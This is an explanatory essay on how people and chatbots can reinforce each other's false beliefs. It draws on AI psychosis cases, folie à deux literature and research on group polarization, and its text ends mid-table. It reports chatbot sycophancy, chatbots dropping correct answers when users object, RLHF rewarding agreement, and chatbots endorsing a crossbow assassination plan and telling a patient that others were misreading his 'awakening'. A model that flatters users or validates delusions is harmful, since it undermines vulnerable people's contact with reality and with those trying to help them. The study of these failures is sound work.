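# Shared delusion between humans and AI as a failure of mutual error correction

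## How two parties correct each other's errors, and how that can fail

Mutual error correction happens when two parties work on the same problem and each fixes mistakes the other has missed, as co-authors do, or programmers who review each other's code. It can fail when each party takes the other's agreement as proof, and both become more confident in something false than either would have been alone. As people have come to do more of their thinking with AI chatbots, reports have appeared of users who left long exchanges convinced of falsehoods that the chatbot had affirmed throughout. A shared delusion of this kind is a false belief that a person holds, that a model's output keeps affirming, and that resists contrary evidence. The term does not imply that the model believes anything.

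Remembering an event with someone else can reduce error, or it can only add confidence. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) describes long-married couples who reconstruct a past event in conversation. They often arrive at a richer and more accurate account because each adds details and corrects the other. But if both start with the same false memory, talking it over can leave them more confident of it than they would otherwise have been. The two conversations may feel much alike to the people having them. Whether a second party reduces error or only adds confidence also matters for research that people do with AI, and for scalable oversight, which means methods that would let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided.

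### False beliefs, overvalued ideas and delusions

People give up an ordinary false belief when they meet evidence against it. Someone who thinks a museum opens on Mondays drops the idea on finding the door locked. By contrast, the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, accept this as a rough description but list its faults. The classic marks of a delusion are certainty, imperviousness to argument and impossible content, but a delusion can lack any of them. These marks also do not cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking.

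The overvalued idea lies between the two. The German psychiatrist Karl Wernicke coined the term in 1892 for patients whose lives revolved around a belief that was exaggerated and emotionally charged but made sense given their personality and circumstances. According to Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Overvalued Ideas*, the current edition of the DSM does not formally define it, and psychiatrists still disagree about where it ends and delusion begins. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers distinguished them by whether an observer could understand how the belief grew out of the person's moods, wishes and experiences. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009), in *Understanding delusions*, write that a person with an overvalued idea retains some doubt, while a deluded person holds the belief regardless of the evidence. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a paper on violent extremism, classifies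 a belief as overvalued if others in the person's culture or subculture share it, and as a delusion if only that person holds it.

These tests can give different results for the same man. Suppose that after weeks of talking to a chatbot, he is certain that his employer has been stealing his inventions. He may admit no doubt, which suggests delusion, but anyone who knows his career can see where the idea came from, which counts against it. The test of whether others share the belief is the hardest to apply, because the chatbot affirms it every day but no other person holds it.

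### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers call such cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis usually means a serious loss of contact with reality, with delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking, and most of the reported cases only partly fit that description. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues examined 17 cases. Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the people involved showed clear signs of delusional belief but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. A paper by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, accordingly uses "delusions" rather than "psychosis" in its title.

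John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he read the press reports and expected a wave of patients, but none came. He and two others have proposed sorting cases by what the AI contributed. It may be a catalyst, setting off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them; an amplifier, worsening an existing illness; a co-author, helping to develop a delusional story and push it towards action; or an object, which is what the delusion is about. Torous thinks the catalyst role is very rare. A person developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably develop schizophrenia without it.

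Nielsen and Osler criticize the concept of AI psychosis. One published definition covers the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged AI use, so an anxious person who sleeps worse after a month of chatting would qualify. The group that proposed this definition thinks "LLM-induced psychological destabilization" is a more precise term. *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025) also reports this preference. Delusions about machines are not new either. In 1810 a physician published the case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, there should be far more clinical cases, given how many people use them. They also worry that people who have merely picked up an odd belief or grown fond of a chatbot will be labeled psychotic,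 and that this will deter them from talking about it. They still think the label can help put political pressure on AI companies.

The argument from numbers is good evidence against a strong and general effect. It is weaker evidence against a rare effect on susceptible people, and weaker still against an effect on people who never become patients. Someone who spends a year and most of his savings on a worthless invention, while sleeping normally and talking coherently, has no reason to visit an emergency department. There is also clinical evidence for an effect. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose psychosis first appeared during immersive chatbot use. Three months later it returned, and she was hospitalized again. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots, so it is unclear how much each contributed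 to the relapse.

For error correction, the diagnosis matters less than what would change the person's mind and whether the chatbot makes that change more or less likely.

### Why a chatbot's answers lean towards the user

A chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation before it. Developers build chatbots on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text from the text so far. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) trace the reported harms to an interaction between human biases and chatbot tendencies. They explain that the model receives the entire conversation again at every turn, along with standing instructions from the company and the user and, in some products, material from a memory store. It then generates a probable continuation of that input. A claim the user made in the third message is therefore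 still part of the input at the fiftieth, as are the chatbot's replies to it. If those replies accepted the claim, the next one is more likely to accept it too.

Chatbots also tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with or validating what the user says regardless of whether it is true. Access to the conversation history does not by itself cause this, since a model could in principle use the same history to flag a contradiction between the user's latest claim and an earlier one. Dohnány and colleagues also describe an overcorrection bias, in which a chatbot too readily drops its first answer when the user objects. This may damage mutual error correction more than sycophancy does, since the chatbot can detect and report a mistake, then withdraw the correction because the user did not like it.

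One likely source of both habits is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a model's initial training, people score samples of its answers, and developers use the scores to adjust the model's parameters so that it produces answers like the higher-scoring ones more often. The scores serve as a proxy for everything the developers want, including accuracy. But people tend to favour information that fits what they already think, and they like being told they are right. A rater may therefore score an agreeable answer above an accurate one, and over many ratings the training comes to reward agreement itself, even if nobody intended it to. Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure and compare it to measuring a scholar's contribution by counting citations. Developers use RLHF partly because it also helps reduce harmful output.

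Better training would not remove the whole problem, because much of what people discuss with chatbots concerns their own lives, and a chatbot knows little about those beyond what they type. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to get a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude took the story as given and suggested talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. A less agreeable chatbot might have asked how she knew about the vault, but it could not have checked whether the inheritance was there.

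### Two calculations

How much a second checker adds depends on whether the two checkers miss the same things. Suppose that each misses a share q of the errors in a piece of work, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses: 0 if one checker's miss carries no information about the other's, 1 if they miss exactly the same items. The share of errors that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the chance that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. If each checker misses 20% of errors, the first term is 4% and the second is 16% times ρ.

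| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

In every row, the second checker catches 80% of all errors when working alone. Testing it alone would therefore give the same score each time, even though at a correlation of 0.5 it catches only 40% of the errors the first checker missed. Errors can be correlated because they share a source, as when both parties learned the same mistake from the same textbook, or because one party defers to the other. A chatbot might catch four in five false claims when they arrive without comment, but far fewer when the user presents them as a personal discovery, so the correlation rises on the errors the user is most attached to. Pairing a person with a machine works best when each is strong where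 the other is weak. The correlation is then negative, so fewer than 4% of errors get past both, and at ρ = −0.25 none do.

The formula covers only whether somebody notices an error, while the second calculation covers how agreement affects confidence. Suppose a person gives an idea a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) and asks a chatbot about it. The person assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to confirm the idea if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each confirmation then triples the odds. The probability rises to 43% after one confirmation (odds of 3 to 4), 69% after two, 87% after three, 95% after four and 98% after five.

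Now suppose that the chatbot was only repeating the user's own view in other words. It would have done so whether or not the idea was true, so its confirmations don't change the odds, and the probability after all five is still 20%. If the first reply was a real assessment and the other four were echoes of it, the probability is 43%. The mistake is double counting, which here means treating a repetition of one's own view as new, independent evidence for it. The person in the example did the arithmetic correctly and need not be gullible or ill. They wrongly assumed that the confirmations were independent, which is hard to notice when the five replies are fluent and worded differently.

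### In what sense a model can share a belief

Dohnány and colleagues borrow the psychiatric term *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people, for their title, but they reject the implication that the chatbot has a delusion. When they write of a chatbot's "beliefs", they mean its capacity to role-play an agent that has beliefs, and they make no strong claim about sentience or about what the model represents internally. On this view, the person believes something, and the chatbot produces the text that a character who believed it would produce. Nielsen and Osler still object that the borrowed term attributes psychosis to a machine.

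In her own paper, Osler also avoids the attribution, but she does so by locating the delusion in the process that links the person to the chatbot. She draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools and people someone relies on. The standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address much as someone else would recall it, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree. The more accessible and personalised a tool is, and the more its user trusts it and consults it automatically, the more fully it is part of the user's thinking.

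She then gives Otto a chatbot in place of the notebook. When asked for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot lists a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist, and perhaps generates a picture of him standing in it. Otto may come to remember a visit that never happened. In Osler's terms, he has hallucinated with the AI, because the error arose inside the process by which he remembers. She admits to using "hallucinate" loosely, and says that readers who dislike the word can read her argument as being about delusions.

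Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", his companion chatbot on the app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. Here the false belief began with the user. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for storing and developing the plan, as a diary might have been, and a quasi-person whose approval made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality. People often rely on each other for that kind of confirmation. Osler, who has tinnitus, checks with her partner whether they can both hear a ringing noise. She suggests that Sarai's approval may help explain why Chail acted, since people with delusions often don't act on them, but she calls this speculation. Clinicians judged Chail to be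 psychotic, with auditory hallucinations as well as delusions, and nobody can say what he would have done without the chatbot.

The two accounts use different terms, but they are easier to reconcile than they seem because neither assumes that the model believes anything. Osler's has the more troubling implication for error correction. Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory largely because he does not stop to question it. The features that make a chatbot a good extension of someone's thinking, such as ready access, a long memory of the user and the user's habitual trust, therefore also make it a poor check on that thinking.

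Nielsen and Osler attribute the weakness to the chatbot's lack of a perspective of its own, which means it offers none of the friction that another person provides. Requiring a perspective seems too strong as a general rule. A pocket calculator has none either, and it corrects people's sums very well because its answer does not change with what they hope to see. A pair whose members may be leaning on each other needs an outside check whose result depends on neither the user's nor the model's opinion, such as an experiment, a proof checker or an uninvolved expert. Osler's paper contains an error that such a check catches. To illustrate a familiar kind of chatbot mistake, she imagines a user who asks whether 3,821 is a prime number and gets the supposedly inaccurate answer "yes", an example she credits to another writer. The chatbot's answer was right, because no prime up to 61 divides 3,821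 and the square of 62 is already larger.

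## Delusions shared between two people

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described pairs of people who shared a delusion, and named this *folie à deux*. They set three conditions for it, as Bhutani and Huremovic (2021) explain in *Folie a Deux*. A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one. The pair live closely together without outside influence, so no one else checks what they believe. The delusion is also somewhat plausible, because it draws on ordinary experience, hopes and anxieties. A fear that the flat is bugged meets this last condition better than a belief that strangers are putting thoughts into one's head.

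According to *Crime and Folie À Deux* (2018), Lasègue and Falret considered the passive partner merely "absurdly credulous", not really ill, and saw the condition as social rather than psychiatric. In their typical pair, therefore, one person had a delusion and the other, who might have corrected it, adopted it instead. Psychiatrists now often call the two the inducer and the recipient.

In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and described four types, which StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, still lists:

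- **Imposed psychosis** is the form Lasègue and Falret described. The recipient accepts the delusion without resistance and soon gives it up once away from the inducer.
- **Communicated psychosis** begins with a long period in which the recipient resists. After giving in, the recipient keeps the delusion even when the two part.
- **Simultaneous psychosis** appears in both people at the same time, usually after some trigger, so neither imposes it on the other.
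- **Induced psychosis** occurs when someone who already has delusions takes on new ones from another deluded person.

The communicated type is the most troubling for error correction, because the recipient objects, perhaps for years, and still ends up convinced. As one explanation, Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, describe a psychodynamic theory in which the submissive partner accepts the delusion to avoid damaging a close and rewarding relationship. They also stress that this seldom happens. Many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never come to share their delusions, so close contact alone is not enough to transmit them.

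### A mother and daughter in Geneva

In *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, Schopfer and Eshmawey (2022) describe a mother in her early seventies and a daughter in her early fifties whom they treated in Geneva. The two had shared an apartment since the daughter's birth. Neither had a psychiatric history, and their neighbours knew them as women of good social and professional standing. After the father died in 2008, they struggled to look after themselves and gradually cut off friends, neighbours and family. They came to believe that the people around them meant them harm. For ten years the mother did not leave the apartment, and the daughter went out only occasionally for necessities. Then an electrician who came to do repairs saw the squalor and the women's condition and called an ambulance.

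The doctors concluded that the mother had held the belief first. In joint interviews she directed her daughter's answers, and during their seclusion the daughter had given her food rations to her mother. When they arrived at the hospital, the mother was obese and the daughter had severe malnutrition and acute kidney failure. This is strong evidence that the mother dominated the household, but weaker evidence that she was the first to suspect the neighbours, because no outsider had been close enough to see the belief begin.

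The content of the delusion made it harder for outsiders to correct. If a neighbour had knocked to ask whether they were well, the two women would have thought the neighbour was part of the plot against them. They had first withdrawn after a death, but once they believed that outsiders were dangerous, staying indoors seemed a sensible precaution. Each then had only the other to question what she believed, and the daughter usually deferred.

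The hospital placed them on separate wards and gave both of them tranquillisers and antipsychotics. Within a few weeks the mother no longer had delusions of persecution. The daughter became less convinced of hers but did not recover completely. When she visited her mother she reinforced the old ideas, so the staff had to limit her visits strictly. This outcome is nearly the reverse of the classic picture, in which the recipient recovers quickly and the inducer remains ill. The doctors diagnosed late-onset schizophrenia in the mother and major depression with severe psychotic symptoms in the daughter, so the supposed recipient had a serious illness of her own. By the time Schopfer and Eshmawey wrote up the case, the two women were living together again.

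The labels "inducer" and "recipient" can therefore suggest a clearer division than exists. *Induced psychotic disorder*, a review of cases published since 1974, reports that influence in these pairs can be circular and that the two people sometimes exchange roles. Bhutani and Huremovic met a mother and daughter to whom they could not assign these roles. The daughter, a 47-year-old in hospital with gastroenteritis, demanded that staff call the FBI, and her mother, who had been sleeping in the room, supported her: "She is telling the truth. You have to believe her!" Psychiatrists normally check a patient's story with someone who knows the patient, but the only person available here was the mother, who shared the delusion. Although she was plainly sincere, her word was not independent evidence.

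### What reviews of the cases found

Two reviews pool the published reports. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, covered the years 1942 to 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, extended the review to 2005 and compared their results with the earlier ones.

| | 1942–1993 | 1993–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs reviewed | 61 | 42 |
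| Pairs in social isolation | 67% or 84% | 64% |
| Average exposure to the inducer's psychosis | not given | 73 months |
| Recipients with another diagnosis | 89% | 29% |
| Recipients with a family history of psychiatric illness | 54% | 29% |

There are two figures for isolation in the earlier period because Silveira and Seeman's abstract gives 67%, while Arnone and colleagues attribute 84% to the same review. Most pairs were isolated by any of these figures, but this does not establish how much isolation raises the risk, since nobody counted the isolated pairs who share no delusion, and doctors may be more likely to publish the more dramatic cases. Isolation can also result from the delusion, as it partly did in Geneva.

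The figure for exposure is also uncertain. Arnone and colleagues report that the relationships themselves had lasted only 31 months on average, which is implausible for a sample made up almost entirely of spouses, siblings, and parents with their children. The table's rows for exposure and relationship length may be mislabelled. Whichever number is right, the typical recipient had lived with the inducer's delusion for years.

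The strongest evidence against Lasègue and Falret's account is that some recipients had a mental illness of their own. The reported rates of 89% and 29% are too far apart for either to be reliable, and Arnone and colleagues warn that differences in method prevent them from combining the two sets. But even in the later set, 6 of the 42 recipients had schizophrenia. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the inducer may only determine when a susceptible person falls ill, and that many recipients would have become ill anyway. Silveira and Seeman likewise concluded that the condition probably affects people who were already predisposed.

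Part of the support for this is thin. Arnone and colleagues point out that a history of psychiatric illness was not significantly more common in inducers (10) than in recipients (5), but a twofold difference can easily miss statistical significance in so small a sample. The review of cases since 1974 found no further evidence of a hereditary predisposition in recipients. The evidence from diagnoses is better and suggests a second reason these pairs fail to correct each other. A daughter may defer to her mother, but she may also share her mother's genes, home and bereavement, so their errors would be correlated even if she never deferred. In all but one of the 42 later pairs, both people came from the same nuclear family.

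### Whether the second person recovers when the pair is parted

The classic claim is that the recipient's delusion fades once the recipient and inducer are separated. Suresh Kumar and colleagues came close to testing this directly. In Kerala, they admitted a 40-year-old woman who believed that her neighbours were using poison and witchcraft to kill her and her son. Her 20-year-old son had come to believe much the same. The doctors put them on separate closed wards, treated the mother, and gave the son no drugs for nearly a week to see whether separation would be enough. He got worse, but after they gave him antipsychotics he recovered fully within a month. After discharge he went to live with an uncle, and both he and his mother remained well over ten months of follow-up.

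A week is a short trial for a belief that he had held for four years, so the case does not prove that separation would have failed, but it does show that doctors cannot always wait. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) describes a case more favourable to separation. A 38-year-old man and his mother, who lived in rural isolation in Hungary, had stopped eating solid food because of delusions about their bodies. Within days of being separated from her, the son was eating again and his delusions were subsiding. But he was also taking an antipsychotic and a sedative, and he had a history of schizophrenia, so the cause of his improvement is uncertain.

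The reviews do not settle the matter either. Of the 42 recipients in the later review, doctors treated 8 by separation alone and gave most of the others medication. Arnone and colleagues infer from this that separation is often not enough. The data only partly support that inference, because a doctor may prescribe medication before seeing whether separation works, and the tables record the treatments given but not how many patients recovered under each. The review of cases since 1974 did find better short-term results when the pair separated than when they stayed together, particularly for children, but long-term results were seldom available. Suresh Kumar and colleagues believe that most patients need several treatments, including antipsychotics and psychotherapy. According to StatPearls, separation can even make the condition worse.

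Some of the disagreement comes from how psychiatrists define the condition. A case counts as imposed psychosis if the recipient recovers after separation, but may count as communicated psychosis if the recipient doesn't. StatPearls advises doctors to consider a different diagnosis when the delusion persists after separation. Doctors who follow that advice will exclude many cases in which separation failed, which will make it look more effective than it is. The safest reading is that separation helps some recipients, and that those with an illness of their own usually need treatment for it.

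The current diagnostic manuals no longer list the condition as a separate diagnosis. The American manual, the DSM, called it "shared paranoid disorder" in its third edition and "shared psychotic disorder" in its fourth. *Folie à deux (et folie à plusiers)* (Enoch, Puri and Ball, 2020) notes that DSM-5 places such cases under "other specified schizophrenia spectrum and other psychotic disorder". That category covers someone whose delusion takes its content from a dominant partner with delusional disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 has a separate code for "induced delusional disorder", which ICD-11 includes within ordinary delusional disorder, according to *Delusional disorder*, an entry in the French medical index CISMeF. A chatbot user does not fit the DSM-5 wording, since a chatbot cannot have delusional disorder.

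### The proposal of bidirectional belief amplification

Dohnány and colleagues argue in *Nature Mental Health* (March 2026) that a person and a chatbot can end up in something resembling *folie à deux*. They call the process bidirectional belief amplification. Suppose a user mentions a suspicion that her coworkers are excluding her. The chatbot, which tends to agree, develops the suspicion in fluent, confident prose. She takes this as the view of a knowledgeable, sympathetic outsider and states her suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply builds on her firmer statement and goes further.

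Dohnány and colleagues predict a bidirectional effect, in which each party's statements push the other's further. A chatbot that always agreed to the same mild degree could still make a user more confident, but its own replies would not escalate. The researchers found the bidirectional pattern when they had one copy of a model play the user and another the chatbot, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) has since reported evidence consistent with it in real chats.

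The proposal relies on common human habits. Raters prefer agreeable answers, and RLHF trains the chatbot to give them. People also tend to reason towards conclusions that comfort them, and users may choose the more agreeable chatbot, much as people choose like-minded friends. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in some people than in others. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and lonely people may spend longer talking to the chatbot. Two of the researchers report similar dynamics among patients in British clinics. The group describes much of its proposal as speculative, and nobody yet knows how common the process is.

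### Where the comparison with chatbots holds

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next week he barely slept, talked at length with ChatGPT, and became convinced that his brain had been rewired and perfected. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative. They had a transcript of the conversation, including the chatbot's replies.

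**Isolation.** The man was still in contact with other people, and his partner and a friend took him to the emergency department. But he later wrote that he had begun to ignore advice from his family, friends and doctors. The chatbot's replies gave him reasons to ignore it. When he asked why he was in hospital, one reply was that people who could not see his "inner awakening" might mistake it for mania or psychosis. This made other people's alarm a sign of their limited understanding. The Geneva women's delusion also made their neighbours less credible to them, but the women stopped seeing their neighbours as well. A chatbot user can see his family every day and still be isolated in the sense that he discounts what they tell him.

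**Dominance.** In the classic pair, one person supplies the belief and has the authority to make the other accept it. A conversation with a chatbot can separate these roles. The user supplies the belief and the chatbot defers, as a submissive partner would, but the user may regard the chatbot as better informed and take its agreement as an expert's endorsement. Shah and Morrin's patient had used AI reliably at home and at work for years, and had come to trust it as a source. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's belief shifts on a general-knowledge task depended more on whether they thought the chatbot was intelligent than on whether they thought it was conscious. If that holds for delusions, treating a chatbot as an expert is more dangerous than befriending it.

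In this case, the user seems to have started the belief, and the chatbot added to it. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his insights, it encouraged him. But it also advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Of the older descriptions, circular influence fits this exchange better than imposed psychosis, because each side built on what the other had contributed.

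**Separation.** The hospital's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", which Shah and Morrin compare to reducing noise or building routine for a patient in an acute episode. Over two weeks the man's sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas diminished. He was also taking an antipsychotic and sleeping tablets and had stopped using psychedelics, so the effect of removing the chatbot is as hard to isolate as the effect of separation in Hungary. Removing it could still have helped with treatment, because he had cited its advice when he refused the antipsychotic in the emergency department.

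### Where the comparison fails

In a human pair, doctors can treat the inducer, and if the inducer recovers, a source of the delusion is gone. A chatbot has no illness to treat, but its developer can change how it responds, and any such change reaches many users at once. Delusions involving chatbots may also develop after less exposure than those in the psychiatric reviews. In those reviews, the inducer and recipient had typically lived with the delusion for years, whereas the man in Shah and Morrin's report fell ill within a week, though the drugs may explain the speed.

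A chatbot also has no life outside the chat. The Geneva daughter took her beliefs with her to another ward and brought them back on visits. A chatbot takes nothing into a new conversation beyond any stored memory and whatever the user repeats. In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) observe that separating the chatbot from the interaction ends the partnership altogether. They think this lack of an independent life also weakens any correction the chatbot offers. A friend who disagrees puts the friendship at risk, so the disagreement carries weight, but a chatbot loses nothing by disagreeing and the user can dismiss its objection as a matter of procedure. In their example, a user who feels understood by a chatbot is told that it does not understand things as people do, and concludes that it must be restricted in what it may say.

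Their philosophical argument probably claims too much, because a correction can be persuasive for its content, whoever gives it. Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. Although this model had nothing at stake, the contrast between the replies made him think about the importance of safeguards. He gives no date for this, and he may have been well on the way to recovery by then.

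His test also depended on questioning a version of the partner with no shared history, which is impossible with a human pair. The Geneva doctors could not question a mother who had never lived with her daughter. A chatbot user can open a new conversation, with stored memory switched off, and ask about the claim without saying whose it is. This removes one cause of correlated errors, because the new replies will not depend on weeks of earlier agreement. It does not remove mistakes that the model learned in training, and the user's wording can still suggest the desired answer. Restarting can also protect a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a user who is dissatisfied with a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start again. A user whose chatbot begins to raise objections can therefore replace it in seconds, whereas the Geneva mother could not have replaced a doubting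 daughter.

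## How agreement in groups makes views more extreme

The pairs in the psychiatric literature had usually lived with a delusion for years, and many of their members were ill. Healthy people can also talk each other into stronger views, and a single meeting may be enough. Psychologists call this group polarization. After like-minded people discuss a question, they tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view. For example, a mildly sceptical group becomes more sceptical.

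### Like-minded groups in two Colorado cities

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 Colorado citizens, some from Boulder, which is predominantly liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is predominantly conservative. The researchers divided them by city into ten groups, usually of six people, and asked every group to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each participant stated their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

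On all three issues, the Boulder participants became more liberal and the Colorado Springs participants more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the researchers' later report, found both changes even in the anonymous statements. People who had gone along with the group out of politeness could have returned to their old opinions there, but on the whole they did not.

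The loss of variety does not by itself explain the shift. Suppose three people rate their support for a treaty at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If each moves to the group's average, they all end at 7, and the group is no more extreme than before. For all three to end at 9, something must push them in the direction they already leaned. The loss of variety still matters for error correction, because the person who gave the treaty a 6 was probably the most likely to notice a flaw in the case for it, and nobody holds that position after the discussion.

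A group can become more extreme and also more accurate, if it grows more certain of something true. But participants in the two cities started apart and moved further apart on the same questions. Where a question has a right answer, as parts of the dispute over global warming do, at least one city's participants must have moved away from it. The experiment was small, though. Members of a group influence each other, so the 63 participants amount to closer to ten independent observations.

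### Why discussion pushes views further

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained polarization by the arguments people hear. Suppose each of six people knows three arguments for a treaty and one against. The arguments in favour differ from person to person, but the one against is always the same point about cost. After the discussion, everyone may have heard ten arguments in favour and still only one against. Each member sensibly becomes more confident because they have learned real reasons to be, but the arguments they heard were one-sided because of who was in the group.

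The rival explanation is social comparison. People want their group to think well of them, and they want to see themselves as holding its values at least as firmly as the others do. A woman who thought of herself as a strong supporter of the treaty finds that everyone else supports it just as strongly, so she takes a slightly stronger position to stay ahead. When several people do this, the group's average shifts. Social comparison requires only that people learn what the others think, whereas Burnstein and Vinokur attribute the shift to hearing the others' reasons. The Colorado groups heard both the opinions and the reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The anonymous answers are evidence against the idea that people only adjust what they say in public, but people may also adjust how they see themselves.

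If a one-sided pool of arguments makes groups more extreme, discussion among people who disagree should turn out differently. The political scientist James Fishkin organises such discussions, with balanced briefing material and moderators. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that at one of them, Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime. The discussions brought out evidence that undocumented immigrants do pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. This fits Burnstein and Vinokur's account. But Fishkin's events differ from the Colorado groups in several ways, and the briefing material may matter as much as the mix of views.

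### Counting one source several times

A group can also polarize when its members already know the arguments and aren't worried about their standing. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. A member's influence in such a group depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate she is. If she talks to everyone on Monday, each of them hears her view again from several others on Tuesday and mistakes the repetition for wide agreement.

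In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 140 people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. The control group saw all four. The other group saw computer A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, who had each averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. Participants knew this, had a diagram to consult, and practised calculating the reports before they began.

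In one round the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the average of 12 and a hidden number. They could recover the hidden numbers by doubling the visible ones and subtracting 12, which turns 10.5 back into 9. Someone who just averages the four visible numbers gets 9.88. The median estimate in this group was 9.2, compared with 7.95 in the control group.

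Skipping the step gives computer A five-eighths of the total weight instead of a quarter, because A supplies one of the four numbers and half of each of the other three. With n messages built in the same way, A's share is

(n + 1) / 2n

when it should be 1/n. At forty messages A gets 51% of the weight and deserves 2.5%. Further messages therefore do not dilute the first source as they should, even though each of them contains something new.

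The true number in that round was 10, so the careless answer happened to be closer. Computer A is as likely to be too high as too low, so over many questions the errors cancel out. On any single question, though, the estimate is too close to A's report. When the true number was 10,000 and A reported 2,543, the correct average was 7,232, but people who saw the correlated reports gave a median estimate of 6,395.

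In later sessions, Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who corrected fully for the repetition, to 1, for someone who ignored it. The median score was 0.68 with correlated reports and 0.05 without. Tripling the pay made almost no difference. A statistical model that sorted participants into two types put about one in six close to full correction. When the task was simplified, the median fell to zero, and the published version (2019) therefore emphasizes complexity as an explanation. The error also persisted in a market where people traded assets on the basis of the same reports. The median score there was 0.69, even though participants had money at stake and learned the true value after every round.

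Enke and Zimmermann suggest that this could explain group polarization. If the members of a group all start from the same information, and each treats the others' opinions as independent, the group counts that information several times and reaches a more extreme view than it supports. They did not test this with discussion groups, and they note that an earlier experiment on persuasion bias in networks had mixed results. The explanation is still plausible in Colorado, where six neighbours who agreed about a treaty may have formed their opinions from the same few newspapers and broadcasts.

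### Pairs that do better than their better member

Combining judgements can work extremely well when they are independent. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a contest at a livestock fair in Plymouth in the early twentieth century, where visitors privately wrote down their guesses of an ox's weight. Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses and found that their average was more accurate than the winning guess.

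Bahrami and his colleagues showed in 2010 that two people can also gain from talking. Each member of a pair watched two very brief displays of six striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast. They answered separately, and if they disagreed, they discussed the choice and agreed on a joint answer. *Joint perceptual decision-making* reports that they could talk for as long as they liked. When the two were similarly good at seeing the difference in contrast, the pair was more accurate than its better member.

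The researchers explain this by how people share confidence. Each partner conveys how sure they are, and the pair goes with the surer one. A partner's sensitivity is a measure of how small a difference they can reliably see. If the two sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that the pair's will be

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

| Weaker partner's sensitivity, as a share of the stronger's | Pair's predicted sensitivity, compared with the stronger partner's |
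|---|---|
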